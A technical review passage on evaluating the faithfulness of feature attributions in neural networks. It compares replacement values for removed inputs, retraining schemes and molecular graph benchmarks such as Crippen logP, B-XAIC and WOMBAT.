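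However, Sum-of-Parts is much less accurate than the original model, with nearly triple the error rate on ImageNet-S. It is also a new model, so its weights explain its own predictions. They are faithful to it by construction, since the prediction is the weighted sum, but they don't show how the original model uses the full input. With redundant evidence, for example, the new model could rely on a group containing one copy while the original responds to any of ten copies.

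The weights would also mean little if the module that forms the groups had already predicted the label and encoded it in the groups' shapes. You et al. checked this by training a network to predict the label from the group masks alone. It reached 0.10 percent accuracy on ImageNet-S, chance level for 1,000 classes, compared with 13.4 percent for masks from the attribution method FullGrad.

In the cosmology task, groups made up of voids (regions with little matter) contributed 50.7 percent on average to predictions of the universe's matter density, while dense clusters contributed 34.0 percent. A physicist can use such a result more easily than scores for thousands of pixels. But when a photograph is divided into 196 patches, each group contains about 39, and you can't tell from the explanation whether the contribution came from one patch or all 39. Overlapping groups also make it hard to tell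 how much a given patch matters overall. Listing interactions between individual patches would be more precise, but there are 19,110 pairs, not counting larger groups.

Wang and colleagues avoid groups by changing how the explanation predicts an effect. They generalize infidelity so that any simple function can supply the prediction, not only a sum of scores. They apply this to graph networks, which pass information along the edges between nodes. With several layers, the effects of edges multiply along paths, so separate edge scores can't capture them. Their method, KEC, fits a function with one term for each path length. They report that it is up to three orders of magnitude more faithful than earlier methods, though by the same measure that KEC minimizes. To present the result, KEC takes the gradient of the fitted function, which gives one number per node and edge, so the explanation that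 people see leaves out the interactions that the function can represent.

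## What replaces the removed elements

All the tests so far run the model on inputs with some elements missing. In the toy models an element can be absent, but most real models need a value in every position. The evaluator therefore has to choose a replacement value, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. If the output then falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the replacement itself.

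What replaces the removed elements matters less when evidence is concentrated, because removing one or two elements changes the output and leaves the rest of the input intact. When evidence is distributed, the output may change only after a large share of the input is removed. Suppose that replacing more than a quarter of the elements halves a model's output, whichever elements they are. The concentrated model's output still drops by 0.8 when it loses its top element. The redundant model's output halves after six removals, even if all ten copies of the evidence remain. Losing evidence lowers its output only once all ten copies are gone, which takes at least ten removals, and by then the input is badly damaged.

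Sridhar and colleagues show this kind of damage in a vision transformer trained to classify brain scans. The model finds a tumor in the full scan. When they black out patches unrelated to the tumor, it predicts a healthy brain, although the tumor is still visible.

A random control helps because removing random elements also damages the input. But the damage cancels only if it doesn't depend on which elements are removed. A solid black block damages an image differently from the same number of scattered black pixels, and attribution methods differ in how scattered their top-ranked pixels are.

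### What each replacement adds or leaves behind

No common replacement value is neutral.

| Replacement | What it can add | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) or the dataset mean | A flat patch with its own color and sharp edges | The outline of the removed region |
| Blur | An unnatural loss of detail | Colors and coarse shapes |
| Noise added to the original values | Grain that photographs lack | Much of the original signal |
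| Mask token | A token that the model may never have met in training | The number and position of the removed tokens |
| Outright deletion | Broken grammar, or an invalid structure in a molecule | Clues in the neighboring elements |
| Samples from other inputs | Evidence for the same class or another one | Little that is specific to this input |
| Generated infill | Plausible content that was never there | Any evidence that the context implies |

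Replacing removed elements with black can add evidence for a class. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white cats, where blacking out parts of a black cat may strengthen the evidence for "black cat". In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) replaced whole images and found that their classifier still confidently predicted a class for most replacement values.

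Replacement values sampled from other inputs can restore evidence by chance, which is most likely when evidence is redundant. Suppose each replacement has a 10 percent chance of containing the evidence that was removed. Replacing the top element of the concentrated model then lowers the output by 0.72 on average instead of 0.8. Replacing all ten copies in the redundant model lowers it by only 0.35 on average instead of 1, because at least one copy returns in 65 percent of cases. Averaging over many samples, known as marginalization, makes these estimates more precise but does not remove the bias.

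A generator that fills gaps from the surrounding context can systematically restore the evidence that was removed. Suppose the ten larger elements of the additive model always occur together in the training data. As long as one of them remains, a good generator will put the others back. The output stays at 1 for the first nine removals and falls by 0.70 at the tenth, so additive evidence looks redundant.

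Picard and colleagues describe a similar failure with a well-known example, a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If the evaluator removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with new snow based on the remaining background, and it may add more snow if the evaluator removes the dog. The infill would be safe only if the model ignored the background, but the evaluator is running the test to find out whether it does.

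### How the replacement value changes the ranking of methods

Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 image classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 replacement values. These included constant colors, noise, shuffled pixels and filters that keep part of an image's frequency content. Under the deletion score, the ranking of the methods changed markedly with the replacement value, so a researcher could choose a value that favors a particular method. The ranking was more stable under the insertion score.

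They argue that this stability is misleading. Insertion starts from a fully replaced image, and on average 80 percent of its score comes from out-of-distribution inputs. A method can do well by restoring a recognizable image quickly, whatever the replacement was. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, comes from inputs still close to normal photographs. But this advantage disappears when evidence is redundant. In the redundant toy model, rankings differ only from the tenth removal on, when at least half the elements are gone.

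Picard and colleagues tested ten replacement values and found that the choice still affected rankings based on the insertion area minus the deletion area. An earlier study had proposed this difference as a more consistent score, but Picard and colleagues suggest that it had not tried replacements that remove much information.

The theoretical argument uses a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b. Setting element i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so removing elements in descending order of wᵢxᵢ gives the smallest deletion area. Integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and gradient times input all produce this order. If the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to an element, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the value of xᵢ, so the best order depends only on the weights.

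Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients, which equal the weights, are optimal under this noise. However, their proof has a sign error. The noise is positive on average, so perturbing an element with a positive weight raises the output. The smallest deletion area therefore comes from starting with the smallest weight, which is the reverse of the gradient order. Take f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (3, 1):

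| Replacement | Outputs, starting with x₁ | Outputs, starting with x₂ | Better for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7, 1, 0 | 7, 6, 0 | x₁ first |
| Added noise, on average | 7, 8, 8.5 | 7, 7.5, 8.5 | x₂ first |

Their broader conclusion still holds despite the error, because the best ranking depends on the replacement value even in a perfectly additive model. An attribution computed against a black reference and a test that adds noise involve different comparisons, so this dependence isn't always a fault of the test. A study should at least state the attribution's reference value and the test's replacement value, and use the same value for both where possible.

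Picard and colleagues also measured how much information each replacement removes, using the fall in the model's logits (its raw outputs before conversion to probabilities). They measured how far each replacement moves the image from the training data, using the distance to the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. Standard replacements that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data.

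An alternative is to generate an image for each model that brings the inputs to its final layer as close to zero as possible, while matching the average frequency content of photographs. This gave a better trade-off, but that doesn't show that the resulting scores identify the more faithful attributions. A patch cut from such an image also may not be neutral when placed in a photograph.

### Deletion and retrieved text in language models

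Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared two ways to handle removed text: deleting the tokens, and retrieval infill, which replaces them with passages from other examples in the dataset after filtering out words that indicate a label. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks and on sentiment classification in six other languages.

Their test resembles sufficiency. It keeps the 20 percent of tokens with the highest attributions, removes the rest and computes

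retention = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty)] / [s(full text) − s(empty)]

where s is the model's score for its prediction. It then does the same for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats. A p-value comes from

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (50 + 1)

so the smallest possible value is about 0.02. The following win rates are for attention used as an attribution:

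| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, the same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews (IMDB) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi sentiment | 44.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-2, Hindi sentiment | 65.4% | 68.8% |

The gap of 44 percentage points in the first row changes which method looks better. For the same model and task, gradients had win rates of 83.7 percent under deletion and 83.4 percent under infill, so attention is slightly ahead under deletion and far behind under infill. But this case is an outlier. Across 21 combinations of model and short-text task, the median gap was 1.7 points, and deletion gave the higher win rate in two-thirds of them.

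On the long reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for most models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four-fifths of a long review damages it badly, while infill preserves its length. They recommend reporting results for both deletion and infill, and treating a disagreement between them as uncertainty about the result.

Other choices in the test matter at least as much. GPT-2's win rate for attention on short film reviews ranged from 43 to 73 percent depending on how the prompt was worded. Its win rate on French reviews is 15.8 percent in the main results. In a separate experiment on French with the same share of tokens kept, the win rate was at least 49 percent for both models tested, including GPT-2.

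The random control doesn't fully correct for the damage either. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced tokens in GPT-2's input with an "unknown" token instead of deleting them, the win rate for attention fell from 59.8 to 12.9 percent. If the damage had affected chosen and random tokens equally, the two methods should have given similar results.

Ties may explain part of such low values, because the win rate counts a tie as a loss. Ties are a particular problem for redundant and joint evidence. The next table shows the test results for the toy models when four of the 20 elements are kept according to the correct ranking.

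| Model | Win rate | Win rate if a tie counts as half |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 80% | 90% |
| Additive | 96% | 98% |
| Redundant | 4% | 52% |
| Joint | 0% | 50% |

The test works very well for additive evidence, because its result depends only on whether the correct elements beat random ones, not by how much. In the redundant model, nearly every random set of four contains a copy and so ties with the correct set. In the joint model, no set of four produces any output.

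Basu and Chakraborty call win rates below 50 percent "anti-faithful" and found them in 18 of 56 English configurations under deletion. By that rule, correct attributions for the redundant and joint models would also be anti-faithful. Exact ties are rarer in real models, but if most random sets almost fully preserve the output, the win rate depends on tiny differences in output.

### Filling the gaps with a diffusion model

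The method of Zhu and colleagues, called FUD, tries to generate realistic infill without restoring evidence for the predicted class. It uses a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually turning noise into something that resembles its training data. For each share of pixels to remove, FUD works as follows:

1. Keep the pixels with the highest attributions and fill the rest with random noise.
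2. Move the image a small step in the direction that the diffusion model estimates will make it more natural.
3. During part of the process, also move it in the direction that lowers the classifier's probability for the predicted class.
4. Reset the kept pixels to their original values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, about 100 times in the experiments, then run the classifier on the finished image.

The combined direction of steps 2 and 3 is

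∇ log P(image) − ∇ log P(class | image)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. A higher final score means that the classifier stays confident for longer as low-ranked pixels disappear. FUD is thus a version of the least-relevant-first curve with a generated replacement.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether an out-of-distribution detector could distinguish the altered images from ordinary photographs. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the detector did no better than chance.

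| Source of the altered images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| Infidelity | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| ROAD (noisy interpolation) | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD's images are the hardest to detect, though ROAD's much simpler interpolation comes close on ResNet-50. FUD takes about four seconds per image and attribution, while filling with black is almost instant.

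The other evidence for FUD is weaker. Zhu and colleagues report that its images score well on measures such as structural similarity (0.75, against 0.27 for insertion and deletion). These measures compare an altered image with the original, so an infill that restored everything would get a perfect score while removing no evidence. Zhu and colleagues describe FUD's images as almost indistinguishable from the originals with up to half the pixels removed.

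They also cite the smoother fall in confidence as an advantage of FUD, and treat plateaus as a sign of unreliability. But a correct curve can have a plateau. In the redundant model, removing the lowest-ranked elements first should leave the output at 1 until the last copy is gone.

Evidence that the generator restores can also hide errors in an attribution. In the additive model discussed earlier, the ten larger elements always occur together. An attribution that ranks only one of them highly should score badly, because keeping that element alone preserves 0.07 of the output. But if the generator rebuilds the other nine from it, the output is 0.70, the same as for an attribution that ranks all ten highly.

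Step 3 is meant to prevent this, but it is unclear how well it works. In the paper's experiments, the correction is on only for the last 5 percent of the steps, after a diffusion model has usually settled the main content of an image. The published pseudocode instead applies the correction early and turns it off near the end.

The correction can also go too far and add evidence against the class, which may itself lower the output. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier, are made the same way, by changing pixels to lower a class's probability. Zhu and colleagues recognize a related risk, so they don't test images that keep only the low-ranked pixels.

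FUD changes the ranking of attribution methods. ISA, a method that searches for important features iteratively, had the best insertion score of 11 methods but came tenth under FUD. Determining which ranking is right would require a model whose true attributions are known.

### Correcting the outputs instead of the inputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the altered inputs as they are and adjust the model's outputs. They target missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions when elements are missing, such as the shift toward "healthy" in the brain scans. To measure it, they compare how often the model predicts each class on intact and on randomly ablated inputs:

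missingness bias = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the same share for ablated inputs. If a model calls half of the intact scans healthy but 90 percent of the ablated ones, the bias is 0.37, using natural logarithms. The measure does not detect random guessing that leaves these shares unchanged, so if the model called a random half of the ablated scans healthy, the bias would be 0.

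MCal passes the model's logits z through a linear correction, Wz + b. It fits W and b so that the corrected prediction on an ablated input matches the original prediction on the intact input as closely as possible. The model's weights don't change, and fitting the correction took at most five seconds in the timed runs.

MCal reduced missingness bias on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, often by more than retraining the model on ablated inputs. It used a separate correction for each share of elements removed, because a single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining. Sridhar and colleagues also found that built-in support for missing values increased the bias of a decision-tree model on two of the three tabular datasets.

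MCal can correct a general bias toward one class, but its training target assumes that a prediction should stay the same after elements are removed. That is reasonable for the redundant model, because removing a random half of the elements almost never removes all ten copies. In the joint model, the same removal destroys the evidence in 31 of 32 cases, but MCal would still learn to reproduce the original prediction, so it could hide real losses of evidence.

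One of the paper's main results is that LIME and SHAP explanations had better sufficiency on the brain scans after the MCal correction. This result is less convincing than it looks because sufficiency improves when the output stays high on ablated inputs, which MCal trains for. The score could therefore improve even if the rankings did not. The attributions also describe the corrected model, which may differ from the one in use.

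### Retraining the model after removal

Another way to avoid out-of-distribution inputs is to train on ablated inputs. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes attributions for the whole dataset, removes the top-ranked elements from every input and trains a new model on what is left. A larger fall in accuracy counts as a sign of better attributions. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings.

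ROAR measures the information left in the data, not what the original model used. Suppose ten elements each reveal the correct label and the original model uses only one of them. A faithful attribution gives that element all the credit. When the evaluator removes it and retrains, the new model learns from one of the other nine and its accuracy doesn't change. The faithful attribution then scores no better than a random one.

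*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., AAAI 2026) identifies a further distortion. ROAR removes the elements with the highest attributions first, so those with negative attributions stay in the input the longest. An element can have a negative attribution and still be informative about the label. For example, a patch of feathers might raise the logit for "kite" by 1 and the logit for another bird by 2. If both logits start at 0 and these are the only classes, the probability of "kite" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, and the patch gets a negative attribution. Once the stronger evidence is gone, the new model can learn to recognize kites from the feathers.

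The direct fix is to rank elements by the absolute value of their attributions. In one test, this lowered accuracy to 6 percent below that of random removal, as expected if the attributions were informative. But the new model can still learn from redundant elements with small attributions.

Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked elements and remove the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. An attribution no longer has to find every copy of the evidence to score well. They also train only the original model's final layer instead of fully retraining the model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, the model can't learn to detect elements that those layers ignore, which ties the result more closely to the original model.

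Their final score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-ranked elements and one for removing the elements with the largest attributions of either sign. On ImageNet it gave these results:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.1 | 30.1 |

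Cai and colleagues support their approach partly by noting that integrated gradients ranked first in small-scale tests, as theory led them to expect. This is partly circular, since the test is meant to show which method is best. They also replace removed elements with the reference value that integrated gradients uses, which favors that method. When integrated gradients did badly on Swin-T, they attributed the result to weaknesses in the method rather than in the test.

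Keeping the top-ranked elements can also leak the label through their positions, as with the FullGrad masks described earlier, even if their contents don't reveal it. Random masks contain no information about the label, so part of an attribution method's lead over the random control could come from the mask shapes alone. Training the final layer on the masks without the image content would show how much.

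## Evaluation on molecular models

For many molecular properties, chemists know which atoms should matter, and for a few they can assign a number to every atom. Researchers can therefore use molecules to compare tests on concentrated and distributed evidence.

Most of the models are graph neural networks, which treat atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer updates every atom's numerical description using those of its neighbors, and a final step, the readout, combines the descriptions of all the atoms into one prediction. Other models take SMILES as input, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC. An attribution for a SMILES model scores characters, including brackets and ring numbers that don't represent atoms, and it can change when the same molecule is written differently. The results below all come from graph networks.

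### A reference score for every atom

Many benchmark tasks depend on a single motif, a small group of atoms in a fixed arrangement such as a benzene ring, so the correct attribution marks only a few atoms. But nearly every atom affects logP, the logarithm of the ratio between a compound's concentrations in octanol (an oily alcohol) and in water. A common estimate, which Wildman and Crippen published in 1999, sorts atoms into types by element and surroundings, gives each type a fixed contribution, and adds up the contributions of all the atoms. These contributions provide a dense reference, with one number per atom.

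In ethanol, if each hydrogen counts toward the atom that carries it, the CH₃ group contributes 0.513, the CH₂ group 0.043 and the OH group −0.557, for a total of −0.001. Large contributions of opposite sign can almost cancel, which is a problem for several scores. Scores that divide by the output, such as the share of the output retained, become meaningless. Removing the OH group, which has the largest contribution in magnitude, raises the output instead of lowering it.

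*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei et al., 2020) tested attribution methods on both kinds of property. The tasks included recognizing a benzene ring, recognizing molecules that contain all three of an amine, an ether and a benzene ring, and predicting logP, with Crippen's contributions as the reference. The three-group task, a case of joint evidence, used a dataset that contained every combination of the groups equally often, so a network couldn't infer one group from another. The paper scored the motif tasks by AUROC, the probability that a relevant atom ranks above an irrelevant one. Integrated gradients and class activation maps (CAM) performed best overall.

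Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021), in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, reran the benchmark for CAM and related methods with 80 trials per setting. These are their results for a standard graph convolutional network, before they added their own training penalties:

| Attribution | Benzene (AUROC) | Amine, ether and benzene (AUROC) | logP (correlation) |
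|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.989 | 0.621 | 0.268 |
| TopRep (CAM with one internal dimension) | 0.991 | 0.556 | 0.205 |
| Grad-CAM, all layers | 0.692 | 0.488 | 0.181 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.678 | 0.475 | 0.130 |
| Random control | 0.614 | 0.500 | −0.086 |

CAM is almost perfect on the single motif (benzene), much weaker on the joint one and poor on logP. TopRep keeps only the internal dimension with the largest output weight. This does not reduce the score on benzene but lowers the scores on the other two tasks, as expected if the network spreads the information for those tasks over many dimensions. CAM multiplies each atom's final description by the output weights, so its scores combine exactly into the prediction. The scores can still be wrong about the role of the input atoms, because by the last layer each atom's description also contains information from its neighbors.

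The random control exceeds 0.5 on benzene, possibly because the benchmark gives a random ranking several chances to do well when a motif repeats. If a molecule has two benzene rings, the benchmark scores the ranking against the first, the second and both together, and keeps the best score. On logP the random control averages −0.09 rather than the expected 0, so small differences in that column mean little.

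Henderson and colleagues say the logP results were poor because the networks learned to predict experimentally measured solubility in water, while the reference scores described logP, a related but different property. If this is right, even a perfect attribution would differ from the reference scores.

But the criticism may be mistaken. Although the benchmark takes its 1,127 molecules from a solubility dataset, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues say the models learn to predict computed logP. The sign of the results supports their account. Solubility in water generally falls as logP rises, so faithful attributions for solubility should correlate negatively with Crippen's contributions, but all the CAM results are positive. Checking the labels in the published code would show which property the models were trained on. Henderson and colleagues proposed training a network on logP itself as a better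 test but did not run it.

### Fidelity scores on graphs

Studies of graph networks usually call the two removal scores fidelity. Fidelity⁺ is comprehensiveness (removing the selected atoms; higher is better), and Fidelity⁻ is sufficiency (keeping only those atoms; lower is better). Sparsity is the share of atoms not selected.

The scores can disagree completely when a motif occurs more than once. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a molecule contains a certain five-atom motif and 0 otherwise. If a 30-atom molecule contains three separate copies of the motif, the atoms within each copy are joint evidence, while the copies are redundant.

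| Selected atoms | Fidelity⁺ | Fidelity⁻ | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three copies | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One copy | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| One atom from each copy | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One copy and one atom from each of the others | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |

Selecting one copy gets the best Fidelity⁻ and the worst Fidelity⁺, while selecting one atom from each copy gets the worst Fidelity⁻ and the best Fidelity⁺. The selection in the last row is the smallest that scores perfectly on both, although no chemist would choose it as an explanation. Azzolin and colleagues have shown more generally that an explanation for a graph network can be highly faithful by one metric and unfaithful by another.

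In *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025) introduce SEAL, a network that splits a molecule into fragments, limits the messages between them and predicts the sum of their contributions. They compare it with six attribution methods on the task of predicting whether a compound blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells. They measure fidelity as the share of molecules whose predicted class changes when the top 10 or 30 percent of atoms are masked, or when only those atoms are kept.

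| Method | Fidelity⁺, 10% | Fidelity⁺, 30% | Fidelity⁻, 10% | Fidelity⁻, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GNNExplainer (learned mask) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| SEAL | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

When only 10 percent of atoms are kept, all six attribution methods have a Fidelity⁻ of 0.49. This would happen if the network assigned every heavily masked molecule to the same class, whichever atoms remained. In that case, the score measures how often the original prediction was the other class. It can't show whether predictions changed because evidence was lost or because the input was unnatural.

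SEAL's large lead is also hard to interpret. The attribution methods explain the predictions of a conventional network, while SEAL explains its own, so the scores come from different models. Musiał and colleagues state that they masked atom features at the input for all models, but then describe removing SEAL's fragment contributions directly, which avoids out-of-distribution inputs. If they removed contributions directly in the main comparison, SEAL had an easier test. The comparison also has no random control.

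### Removing part of a molecule

Deleting an atom from a molecule may leave something that is not a molecule, whereas deleting a word from a text still leaves a string of words. Each atom forms a characteristic number of bonds, called its valence (four for carbon). Deleting an atom leaves its neighbors with too few bonds, and deleting one from the middle of a chain also splits the molecule in two.

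Removing part of a molecule can create a motif that the original didn't contain, because chemistry software may automatically repair the structure that remains. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026) point out in *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* that the toolkit RDKit fills a freed valence with hydrogen. If a nitrogen bonded to three carbons loses one of them, it becomes a nitrogen with two carbons and a hydrogen, which is a different chemical group.

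A valid repair also changes the effect of a removal, even for a property defined as a sum. The next table gives Crippen's estimate for ethanol, recalculated after removing each group and repairing the result.

| Group removed | Repair | Result | Change in estimate | Group's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH₃ | Add a hydrogen | Methanol | −0.39 | 0.513 |
| CH₂ | Join the two ends | Methanol | −0.39 | 0.043 |
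| OH | Add a hydrogen | Ethane | +1.03 | −0.557 |

If removals only subtracted the contributions, the changes would be −0.513, −0.043 and +0.557. The actual changes differ because an atom's type depends on its neighbors. Removing the OH group changes the type of the neighboring carbon and raises that carbon's contribution by 0.47. One can reasonably attribute this rise to the carbon or to the oxygen, and the estimate is the same either way. So even a network that reproduces Crippen's logP perfectly has more than one defensible attribution, and a correlation below 1 with the published contributions doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

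Chemists have several ways to make removals more meaningful. Substructure masking, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, masks whole functional groups or fragments and records the change in the prediction. This fits how chemists think about molecules and removes joint evidence as a unit when that evidence lies within one fragment. But the masked molecule is still an unnatural input for the network.

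Masking can be avoided by using matched molecular pairs, which are two real molecules that differ at one site, such as ethanol and ethane. If this small change causes a large difference in a property, chemists call the pair an activity cliff or property cliff. Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021) built benchmarks from such pairs in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*. For hERG, they chose pairs whose potency differed more than 100-fold, kept them out of the training data and used the atoms that differed as the reference.

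This reference describes the laboratory result, which the network may not have learned. The hERG networks had a root-mean-square error of 1.23 to 1.36 on a logarithmic scale where a 100-fold difference is 2. On a second cliff task, inhibition of a drug-metabolizing enzyme, AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.62. A faithful attribution for such a network need not mark the atoms responsible for the cliff. A better use of the pairs would be to compare the difference between the network's two predictions with the attribution on the atoms that changed. Selecting property cliffs also favors concentrated evidence, since one site makes most of the difference. Pairs with small differences would be more informative about properties like logP.

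### Networks trained to find known motifs

Rao and colleagues also tested toxicity, which many different motifs can cause. Their references were lists of structural alerts, 46 for mutagenicity and 12 for liver damage. On liver damage, the networks classified 38 to 43 percent of compounds correctly, about as well as always guessing the largest of the three classes, which contains 39 percent of the compounds. The attributions still matched the alerts with an accuracy of 0.835 to 0.938, and Rao and colleagues conclude from this that the networks had detected the underlying relationships. The result gives little support for that conclusion because the networks barely predicted liver damage. Attribution accuracy can also be high because most atoms belong to no alert.

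Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk introduced the B-XAIC benchmark in 2025. It has 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks that networks can learn almost perfectly, each with a known set of relevant atoms. Musiał and colleagues report these AUROC values for attributions on molecules that contain the relevant pattern. Indole is a nine-atom double ring, and PAINS are structures known to interfere with many laboratory tests. The last row gives the AUROC of the network's own predictions.

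| Method | Phosphorus | Halogens | Indole | PAINS | Ring count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| SEAL | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Network's predictions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

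Integrated gradients is perfect when single atoms decide the answer and worse than chance when the answer depends on all the rings in the molecule. It would be easy to conclude that the method fails on distributed evidence. But a network can count rings without looking for them. In any connected molecule,

number of rings = number of bonds − number of atoms + 1

A network could therefore halve each atom's number of bonds, subtract 1, sum the results over all atoms and add 1. An ordinary ring carbon with two ring neighbors gets 0, the same as a carbon in the middle of a chain, while a branching atom gets 1/2. This network would be right about every molecule, but a faithful attribution would score badly against a reference that marks ring atoms. There is no evidence that the tested network works this way, but its perfect accuracy doesn't rule it out.

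SEAL scores 0.98 on ring counting partly because of its design. Its fragmentation rules separate rings from side chains, and all atoms in a fragment receive the same attribution, so its explanations follow ring boundaries by construction. On boron, which often sits inside larger structures that the rules don't split, SEAL scores 0.88, while integrated gradients scores 1.00.

B-XAIC also checks molecules that lack the pattern, in which no atom should stand out. It uses the interquartile range, the distance between the first quartile Q₁ and the third quartile Q₃ of the atoms' scores. An atom stands out if its score is outside

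[Q₁ − 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁), Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁)]

The outlier check is sensible for false alarms on one or two atoms, but it misses false alarms spread over many. Suppose an attribution gives some atoms in a 20-atom molecule a score of 1 and the rest 0. If four atoms score 1, both quartiles are 0 and all four count as outliers. If ten score 1, the quartiles are 0 and 1, the permitted range is −1.5 to 2.5, and the attribution passes. A method that gives every atom the same score always passes. The check has no counterpart for logP, because every molecule has atoms that contribute to it.

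### Networks with hand-set weights

One can know what a network uses by setting its weights by hand. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 networks, each of which detects one motif in real molecules. A message passes along a bond only if the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond all have the required properties. A threshold on the sum of the messages lets the network require a certain number of neighbors. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules from the PubChem database, including, for each motif, more than five million molecules without it. The molecules may contain rings, but the motifs don't, because ordinary graph networks can't reliably detect rings.

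Each network comes with two readouts. One takes the maximum over all atoms at which the motif could be complete. The other is a bounded version of "at least one", built like the redundant toy model. The two give the same classifications, but not the same attribution scores:

| Method | Mean AUROC, maximum | Mean AUROC, bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
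| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX (searches for one subgraph) | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer (trained explainer network) | 0.536 | 0.536 |

With the bounded readout, the output is flat once the motif is present, so gradients are 0 and the two gradient methods drop to chance. With the maximum readout, gradients reach only one copy of a repeated motif. The reference marks all copies, so an attribution that marks only one scores lower. For example, in a molecule with two six-atom motifs and eight other atoms, an attribution that marks only one motif has an AUROC of 0.75. Under the rule of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, which accepts any copy, its AUROC would be 1. The scores differ only because the two rules treat redundant evidence differently.

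Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs with the bounded readout. For one of the remaining three, it misranked atoms in about 15 percent of molecules, and the known weights reveal why. The method multiplies all input features by a fraction α that rises from 0 to 1. One unit in the network detects a nitrogen with four carbon neighbors. Each carbon's message is a product of three features, so it equals α³, and the unit's value is

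max(0, 4α³ − 3)

Once α passes 0.91, slightly increasing any of the four carbons raises the unit's value and can raise the output. One of these carbons is outside the motif, so it gets a positive attribution even though removing it from the real molecule doesn't change the network's prediction. This attribution comes entirely from fractional atoms, which exist only along the method's path.

Matuszek and colleagues used this insight to build a network on which integrated gradients spreads its attribution. The network detects an aldehyde, a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another atom. The original version needs one layer, while the new one has six, four of which only pass signals on. An atom must have a neighbor to pass a signal on. Every atom in an ordinary molecule has one, so the extra layers don't change the predictions. But along the integration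 path, they make each signal depend on the strength of the surrounding atoms.

Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule on the original version but in only 7.6 percent of them on the new one, where its mean AUROC was still 0.97. A mean this high is possible even when the ranking contains an error in nearly every molecule. The motif makes up about 15 percent of the atoms, or three in a molecule of 21, which gives 54 pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant atom. An AUROC of 0.97 means that one or two of these pairs are in the wrong order.

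The motif alone keeps the output at 1, so removal tests would show that the network uses fewer atoms than this attribution suggests. In these networks, zeroing an atom's features has exactly the same effect as deleting it, so the usual doubts about masked inputs don't apply.

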